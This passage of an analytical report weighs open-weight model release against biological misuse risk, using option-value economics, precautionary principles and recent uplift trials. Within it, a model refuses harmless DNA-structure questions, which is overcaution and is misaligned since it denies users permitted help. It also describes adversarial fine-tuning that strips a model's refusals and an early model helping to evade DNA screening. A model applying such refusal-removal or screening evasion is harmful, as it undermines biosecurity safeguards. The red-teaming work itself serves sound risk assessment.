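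In one of Epstein's models, a planner can pave any share of a piece of farmland now and more of it later, but can never turn road back into farm. The better the information the planner expects to receive, the less land they should pave at the start. Epstein adds that extra detail in that information has no effect if it leads to the same action. For example, a planner who would pave more land on hearing either of two reports doesn't need to know which one is true. Similarly, a developer that would withhold a model's weights whichever pathogen the model might help with gains little from a test that identifies the pathogen.

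In other choices of degree, the prospect of better information can increase or decrease how much someone commits irreversibly. Epstein considers a person who divides their wealth between spending now, which is irreversible, and saving for two later periods. They will learn something about the return on savings before deciding how to divide those savings between the later periods. This prospect encourages them to save more, because with more savings they can make more use of what they learn. But better information also improves their prospects, which makes saving less necessary. The balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike proportional swings in what they can spend. The prospect of better information raises saving if this measure is below 1, reduces saving if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

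A firm faces the same ambiguity in another of Epstein's models. It must order machines first, then gets better information about the price of its product, and then hires workers. If workers can easily do the machines' job, expecting this information leads the firm to order fewer machines and stay flexible. If they can't, it orders more, because without the machines it couldn't expand if the news was good.

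These results don't change the base example, because a particular set of weights is either published or not. They matter more to a developer choosing how much to publish, such as a small version of the model, a larger one, or one trained without some of the biology. For that developer, expecting to learn more is not always a reason to publish less. If it expects good tests and stronger defences within a year, it might reasonably accept a little more exposure now, for the same reason that the saver with better prospects spends more.

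Economists disagree about how often such exceptions arise. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the usual effect, where the prospect of learning favours flexibility, holds more widely than people generally recognise. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker gains flexibility. It still fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which is also when Epstein's saver saves less.

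Epstein also assumes that information arrives over time regardless of what the person chooses. This may not be true of AI models. Outside researchers can examine published weights in ways the developer might never have thought of, and a release shows who uses the model and for what. This knowledge comes too late to change the decision to release that model, so a calculation for a single release correctly leaves it out, but it could improve the developer's next decision. A company that expects to release a series of models should therefore count it as a benefit of publishing, at least for early models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

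### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

In the base example, only publishing is irreversible. Waiting loses a year of benefit, and then everything continues as before. The first reply to the argument is that withholding the weights causes lasting losses too. Climate economists also have to weigh irreversibility on both sides, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and money spent on cutting emissions often can't be recovered.

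Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between irreversible damage and irreversible investment. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage turns out to be serious and permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports a result from Kolstad's earlier work: faster learning lowers initial emissions if a policy has no sunk costs, but the effect of uncertainty on early emissions is ambiguous if the costs are at least partly sunk. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) likewise finds that lasting climate damage adds option value to early action, while irreversible investment favors waiting.

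The net effect depends on the numbers. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a small change in them reverses it. A policy would have a sunk cost of $2 billion and end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays at 2% a year, and future costs and benefits are discounted at 4%. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability.

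An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy immediately, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage rises to $30 saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and causes $1.243 billion in extra pollution damage, so waiting is better than acting now by $0.087 billion. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead and nothing else changes, the damage lasts longer. The extra damage from waiting then rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion.

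Withholding a model's weights is like adopting Pindyck's policy, since it prevents a lasting harm but may cause lasting losses. The decay rate corresponds to how quickly substitutes and better defences make a published model harmless. The example favours withholding if that takes many years, but it can favour release if that happens quickly and the losses from withholding are permanent.

Pindyck also examines a policy that can be partly undone. If the government can recover 90% of the $2 billion by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting now is better than waiting by $0.098 billion, even with the faster rate of decay. If it can recover less than 62.5%, cancelling would never be worthwhile, so the option to cancel doesn't affect the decision. This is a numerical example of premise 4. The more a developer can recover by ending a delay, the stronger the case for starting one. If the delay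 permanently drives away users and researchers, the option to publish later is worth less.

One of Pindyck's results does not carry over to open weights, so it is not a reason to hold off on restricting them. In his 1998 model, the cost of pollution changes unpredictably all the time, and more uncertainty always means that society should wait longer before adopting the policy. In his main example, society should adopt the policy at $16 of damage per ton if the future is certain, but wait until the damage reaches $32 if it is uncertain. Pindyck gets this result because postponing the policy for a month adds only a month's emissions, while adopting it commits society to the full cost. With open weights, postponing a restriction for a month can commit society to all the future harm from a model published in that month.

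Another of Pindyck's results does carry over. He finds that the value of waiting depends entirely on the outcome in which someone who had committed early would regret it, a principle he credits to Bernanke. A government that adopts a climate policy regrets it if the damage turns out to be low, so only the $10 case matters to his calculation. A developer that publishes regrets it if the model is dangerous. In the base example, waiting for the test has a 0.1 probability of avoiding a net loss of 900 and a 0.9 probability of forgoing a benefit of 10, so its value is 90 − 9, or 81 again. The benefits that a safe model would bring after the first year don't affect this value, because a developer that waits collects them too. They are therefore no argument against a one-year delay, unless the delay itself would reduce them.

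If a year's delay would cause further lasting losses, their expected value must be subtracted from the 81 units gained by waiting. In the base example, publishing now becomes the better choice if that expected loss exceeds 81 units. If the developer will learn nothing during the year, any such loss makes publishing now the better choice.

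## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unknown

Calculating the option value of a delay requires a probability that the model is dangerous. The base example used an invented figure of 0.1, and lowering it to 0.01 reversed the answer. Many people doubt that anyone can supply a real figure, since there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to base it on and no safe way to test the whole path to an attack. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require probabilities, and lawyers and philosophers have developed precautionary principles for similar cases.

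### Maximin and minimax regret

In the base example, releasing the model yields 100 if it is safe and −900 if it is dangerous (100 minus a loss of 1,000). Never releasing it has so far yielded 0. Suppose instead that never releasing it causes a lasting loss, *L*, whether or not the model is dangerous, because people who would have used it go without. For any *L* below 900, the choices compare as follows.

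| Choice | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −900 | −900 | 900 − *L* |
| Withhold | −*L* | −*L* | −*L* | 100 + *L* |

The maximin rule selects the option with the least bad worst case. That means withholding until *L* exceeds 900.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Withholding a model that turns out to be safe falls short of the best result by 100 + *L*, and releasing one that turns out to be dangerous falls short by 900 − *L*. The rule therefore favours withholding until *L* reaches 400.

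The two rules conflict when *L* is between 400 and 900. If *L* is 600, maximin favours withholding, because a loss of 600 is better than a loss of 900. Minimax regret favours release, because the possible regret is 300 for releasing and 700 for withholding. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that people have offered both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle, and objects that one principle can't be identical to two contradictory rules.

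In this example, each rule gives the same answer as maximizing expected value with a particular probability of danger, *p*. Release has an expected value of 100 − 1,000*p* and withholding has a value of −*L*, so release is better when *p* is below (100 + *L*) ÷ 1,000. Maximin gives the same answer as setting *p* to 1, and minimax regret gives the same answer as setting it to 0.5.

| Lasting loss *L* | Maximin | Minimax regret | Release has the higher expected value if *p* is below |
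|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withhold | Withhold | 0.10 |
| 100 | Withhold | Withhold | 0.20 |
| 400 | Withhold | Tie | 0.50 |
| 600 | Withhold | Release | 0.70 |
| 900 | Tie | Release | 1.00 |

Someone who refuses to assign the danger a probability may find it odd to act as if it were certain, or as likely as not. The last column also shows that a developer may not need an exact probability. If the developer is confident only that *p* is below 0.2, and *L* is more than 100, it can release the model on expected value alone. But all three rules require a rough estimate of *L*.

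Maximin also has the drawback of considering only the worst case. It would favour withholding a model whether its release, if safe, was worth 100 units or 100,000. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which Steel lists: nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe, it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Open weights fit these conditions badly. Withholding one model does not guarantee safety if a thief can steal it or a rival can publish its equal, and whether withholding sacrifices little is disputed. Steel adds that when all four conditions hold, the decision is easy and many other rules lead to the same choice as maximin, so the restricted rule gives little guidance for harder cases.

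A good test would resolve most of the disagreement between the two rules. Suppose the developer can wait a year for a perfect test and the delay causes no lasting loss. The developer then gets 90 if the model is safe, and −*L* if the model is dangerous and it withholds the weights for good. The largest regret from waiting is 10, so minimax regret favours waiting unless *L* is above 890. Under maximin, waiting and withholding have the same worst case, but waiting is better if the model is safe. The choice of rule matters much more when no such test will be available.

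### Sunstein's precautionary principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

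Both principles could apply to a dangerous open-weight model. Under the first, the developer or a regulator would give up some benefit now, such as the 10 units from the model's first year, to keep the choice open. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what anyone will learn in the meantime and how much of *L* the delay itself brings about. The second principle is closer to maximin, but "special precautions" can include many measures less strict than withholding a model forever.

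Sunstein (2003) had earlier criticised a much stronger kind of precaution in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, which he summed up as being cautious until someone has established safety. He argued that this forbids too much, because regulation creates risks of its own. Steel calls the full criticism the dilemma objection. The weak version of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, which hardly anyone denies. The strong version requires precautions against every serious and scientifically plausible threat, and often prohibits those same precautions.

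If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid a choice, a developer may neither publish a model's weights nor withhold them. Publishing them might help someone start a pandemic, but withholding them might leave defenders without a tool they need during one, or help concentrate power in a few companies.

### Replies to the charge of incoherence

Defenders of precaution have tried several replies, and Steel rejects most of them. One is to ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but the contradiction remains whenever the threats on both sides pass the threshold.

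Another reply, from Per Sandin, is that precaution makes sense only relative to the danger being addressed. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel, however, sees no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. By Steel's reasoning, a biosecurity team could not call withholding the weights "the cautious option" just because its job is to think about pathogens.

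Some philosophers argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel replies that regulating is also an act, so a government has a duty not to cause harm through its regulations. His reply works against a legal ban on open weights, but it is weaker against a developer that declines to publish, because withholding weights is an omission rather than an act. The developer would still need to explain why giving a tool to millions of people counts as harming the victims of the one person who misuses it.

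Steel's own solution starts from a template with blanks for how much evidence there must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Filling in the blanks gives a particular version of the precautionary principle. He then requires the precaution to be proportionate. *Consistency* requires that the version that justifies a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires people to choose the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

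One version of the precautionary principle restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Publishing a highly capable biology model probably meets that condition. If withholding the model would cause only ordinary losses, such as slower research, this version supports withholding without contradiction. If withholding also has a plausible route to catastrophe, it fails the consistency test, and its supporters have to find another precaution or a version with a stricter standard of evidence that only one of the two threats meets. Among precautions that pass, efficiency favours a short delay over permanent withholding if both would prevent the harm. Steel's approach therefore also depends on *L*, first on whether the loss is catastrophic and only then on its exact size.

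This answers the claim that precaution must always forbid everything, but it doesn't guarantee a verdict, since there may be no consistent version of the principle that favours either side. It also remains disputed whether precaution can serve as a formal decision rule. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) defends a theorem he had published about a decade earlier. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintains that the theorem does not establish incoherence. Peterson notes that Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic, but they disagree about its scope and the plausibility of its assumptions.

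### The burden of proof

Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This rule stops opponents of a safeguard from demanding complete proof of danger, but it does not require a developer to prove that its product is safe.

The strong kind of precaution that Sunstein criticised requires proof that a model is safe before its release, and so does the evidence-first rule that Özcan and colleagues propose. Such a rule amounts to a ban if Krueger is right that tests can never show safety. The opposite rule would require critics to prove danger before anyone restricts a release, but the clearest proof would be an attack, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

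Between these extremes, the standard of proof can depend on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In the base example, a developer should be more than 90% sure that the model is safe before releasing it if withholding it would do no harm, more than 80% sure if *L* is 100, and more than 50% sure if *L* is 400.

Critics of this argument reply that accepting a scientific claim is different from acting on it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to someone else. A developer told that a model is 85% likely to be safe would withhold it if *L* were 0 and publish it if *L* were 100.

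### American policy since 2024

The US government faced the burden of proof in 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open weights at President Biden's request. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

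Developers could go on publishing in the meantime, so in practice those who wanted restrictions had to justify them. NTIA acknowledged that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. Monitoring could then help only with later models.

Closed models may give some warning of what open models will later be able to do, and NTIA recommended measuring how long open models take to match them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two estimates of this lag from government evaluators in 2026. The evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. These are overall comparisons and do not establish the gap in biology. If that gap is similar, officials who found a danger in a closed model would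 have roughly half a year to act before an open model matched it.

The government has since intervened more forcefully against closed models than open ones. The June 2026 export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

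Open models have so far avoided comparable controls. The government's voluntary review, which President Trump ordered in June, exempts Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had completed its process. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a July New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning them all. The matter was still unsettled in December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, according to Dille's (2026) *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

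The government placed its firmest controls on closed models, which a developer can withdraw, and did not restrict open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. If irreversibility were the only concern, the open-weight models would face the firmer controls. One explanation is that the closed models were more capable, and that the immediate worry was their ability to find computer vulnerabilities.

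In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends a similar policy of waiting for evidence. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they start, so campaigners should press for action in advance only when waiting for a first, small disaster would be too late. He thinks bioterrorism is not such a case, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects the first few deaths to bring a ban while the danger is still small.

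Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small disaster might not come before the large one. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make an early warning more likely. But in the earlier example of 20 attackers a year, the model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. At that rate, the warning would have to come from failed attempts. A ban also would not undo earlier releases, so his rule works only if the first warning comes before developers release a model that could enable a much worse attack.

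### The unilateralist's curse

So far, this section has assumed that one developer makes the decision. When several developers hold similar models, the one most optimistic about safety can decide for everyone by releasing its weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

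Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If *N* developers judge independently, the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each has a 10% chance of error, this probability is about 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. This is true even if every developer wants only to do good and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

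In the base example, where a dangerous model does a net 900 units of harm, one developer with a 10% chance of error causes an expected loss of 90. Five such developers cause an expected loss of about 369, if releases after the first do no further harm.

Irreversibility worsens the unilateralist's curse because other developers cannot undo one developer's mistaken release. If weights could be recalled, the others might persuade that developer to withdraw them, and the harm would last only until it did. Wrongly withholding a safe model is easier to correct, because if four developers do so, a fifth can still publish a similar one. Bostrom and colleagues accordingly find no comparable problem when an action is beneficial, since someone will probably take it.

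The 41% figure depends on developers making errors independently. Developers who rely on the same benchmarks or outside evaluators will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, however many developers there were. Commercial pressure, by contrast, increases the chance. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance of a wrongful release among five independent developers would be about 67%.

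Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, demanding a larger expected benefit before acting, or deferring to a group decision. A majority vote among the five developers would reduce the chance of a wrongful release from 41% to just under 1%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake independently. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the following February, when the Asilomar conference produced guidelines for resuming the work.

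Group decisions can also block the release of a safe model. If all five developers had to approve a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the chance of at least one mistaken veto would be 41%. Under a majority vote, a single mistaken objection would not block the release.

Another objection is that many advances came from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case against the curse mainly on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. A good record would also be weak evidence about releases whose possible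 harm far exceeds their possible benefit, as in the base example, where one dangerous release cancels the benefits of nine safe ones.

The unilateralist's curse gives a developer reason for caution if it finds that only it thinks a release is safe, even when it can't estimate the probability of harm. But one developer's caution does little to reduce the total risk. If one of the five developers decides never to release, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the others will wrongly do so. A national law could bind every developer in a country, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that the same problem arises between countries, because the government most favourable to release decides for the rest.

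## Judging what a delay can teach without a safe test

In the base example, a year's delay is worth 81 units if the developer can run a perfect test and nothing if the developer learns nothing. Real delays fall somewhere between, because nobody can measure biological uplift directly. To do that, researchers would have to let two groups attempt attacks, one with the model and one without, and count the successes. Instead, they use proxy tests, which measure something safer that they expect to correlate with the danger.

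### What each proxy measures

| Proxy | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Whether the model answers hard biology questions correctly | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Agentic benchmark | Whether the model can finish a long computer task by itself | Laboratory work |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | How well the model scores after experts have trained it to be as dangerous as possible | People, laboratories and better training methods that others find later |
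| Novices at a computer | How much more accurately people answer when they have a model | Laboratory work |
| Novices in a laboratory | How many people complete real procedures with harmless material | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, handling a dangerous agent and releasing it |
| Monitored use of a hosted model | What customers ask for | People who avoid monitoring, and what customers do with the answers |

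Benchmarks are the quickest of these. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, tested an OpenAI model shortly before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research. The expert baseline is 21.6%.

In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind a large laboratory trial explains that companies could once help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on such tests. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

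Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people understand the operational side of bioweapon development less well than the design and production of a pathogen, which most evaluations cover. The article gives the example of a chemical attack in 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult might have killed hundreds or thousands if it had been better at releasing the sarin. A model that helped with the last stages of an attack could be very dangerous without scoring any higher on a virology benchmark.

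### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants made a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent marker.

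The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

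The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

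The trial was too small to settle whether models help, because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from 6% to 12%:

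*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Active Site's groups were less than a quarter of this size.

A rise from 6% to 12% in the laboratory could matter a great deal. If an attacker had a 1 in 120 chance of getting through all the other stages, it would raise their overall chance of success by 1 in 2,000, the same increase as in the earlier example of 20 attackers a year. The trial didn't estimate the chance of getting through those other stages. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

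These omissions make the trial's tasks easier than a real attack, but other features of the trial could understate the danger. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image to them. A determined attacker might spend more time and use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

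### How long a null result lasts

How long this null result (a finding of no significant difference) remains useful depends on why it occurred. If the novices failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, a better model might not help them much. But if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the next generation of models could change the result.

To find the reason, researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The clearest evidence comes from the DNA-assembly task, where participants had to select the right pieces of DNA before starting the laboratory work. This selection needs only a computer, so a good model should be able to help with it.

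According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had a chance of succeeding, 12 completed the task (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, although many of them had also requested wrong ones. Because only 12 of those 56 completed the task, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

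If all 60 had received the right advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the selection right may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the analysis weakens the claim that a lack of practical skill protects the public no matter what information the model provides.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Another trial would be needed to show whether better advice helps more novices complete the laboratory work.

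New models come out faster than trials can test them. According to METR's post, setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last session. A developer deciding about a new model in February 2026 therefore had careful results about models from the previous summer.

A null result stays valid longer for one particular set of weights, because the weights don't improve after publication. But users get better at using them, and the post notes that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A developer that publishes weights needs to know what people will be able to do with them for as long as they remain dangerous, while a trial covers only what novices can do with them at the time it is run.

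The METR post proposes running trials about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards. The proposal explicitly does not cover releases that nobody can roll back.

Even a clear result might change a decision less than expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Suppose a developer in the base example likewise doubled its probability of danger after a year's trial. If it started at 0.05, it would move to 0.10 and withhold the model, because publishing at that point is worthwhile only below 0.09. If it started at 0.02, it would move to 0.04 and still publish.

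### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a far larger effect. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

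The multiple makes the gain sound larger than it was in absolute terms. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models were still wrong most of the time. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Both studies can be right. A problem at a computer ends with an answer, which a language model can produce. In the laboratory, participants also had to judge the answer and carry it out by hand. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The same gap exists in medicine, where models do very well on standardised tests. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial of nearly 1,300 people, in which those who consulted a model about a medical scenario made no better decisions than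 those who used other sources. The people consulting a model often didn't know what to tell it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. People who keep a published model for years have time to close that gap. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, even though the models had safeguards. For the kind of information studied, hosting a model may therefore have offered less protection than one would expect from its filters.

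### The gpt-oss study

The release of gpt-oss shows what a developer can learn in weeks. OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025, and when it published the weights, it also published a study of how dangerous an attacker could make them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and web searching, using OpenAI's best internal methods. This is a more demanding test than examining the version the developer intends to publish, because it accounts for what others may do to the weights afterwards.

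The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open model, usually by a small margin but clearly so on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions. In four further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

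OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

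The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same adversarial training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI's biology training data were limited and its tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The study involved no novices, so it measured the model's abilities relative to substitutes, not how much the model would help any person. Apart from the tests with SecureBio, OpenAI evaluated its own model against a threshold it had set.

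Wallace and colleagues do not date their experiments, so it is uncertain how much of this came from the delay. SecureBio finished its tests before two of the rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out in July 2025, so the tests probably preceded the postponement. OpenAI's own comparisons with those two models must have come later. The extra weeks therefore at least improved OpenAI's knowledge of rival models, which a developer can gain quickly and without any dangerous experiment.

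SecureBio also learned quickly from testing GPT-6.2 Astra. It received the model on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version had refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. Before the launch on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all of them. The correction was useful for a hosted model but would be worth much less in published weights, because RAND found that users can remove refusals cheaply.

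### Learning from hosted and public models

A developer can also learn by offering the model as a service during the delay and monitoring its use. The most obvious evidence of danger would be an attack, but the absence of one proves little. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3. One year without an attack is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three a year. In the earlier example, the model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, and ruling out a higher rate at the same confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

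Attempted attacks are more common than successful ones, and the developer of a hosted model may see them in its customers' requests, but attackers are hard to tell apart from biologists. Suppose a million people ask the model about biology and 20 of them are planning an attack. If a filter catches 18 of the 20 but also flags one in every thousand of the others, the developer would have about 1,000 innocent customers to investigate along with the 18. Such false alarms do occur. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher complains that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

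A careful attacker who expects monitoring would prefer an open model on a private computer, so the malicious requests a developer sees come disproportionately from careless ones. The developer also learns only how people use the filtered version, while a release would give them an unfiltered one.

Anyone can test models that other developers have already published, which provides a different kind of evidence. The same researcher and a colleague gave several models one harmless question about a laboratory technique, for $4.59 in all. The colleague, an expert in the subject, scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the one from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question marked by one person is weak evidence, but a developer could run the same comparison with hundreds of questions and several graders who don't know which model wrote which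 answer. The developer would then know more about the baseline, *p*₀, against which to measure its own model's uplift.

Public models reveal much less about misuse, since nobody can see most of what people do with them. The lack of known attacks is also hard to interpret, because attacks were rare before AI. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain its deadliest modern biological attack. Very few people with the skill to carry out such an attack want to do so. A model could therefore give many people real uplift for years before one of them tried to kill anyone.

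A developer can learn this without releasing its own model by waiting to see what happens with a rival's open model. If every developer waited for the others, none would learn it.

### What an imperfect test is worth

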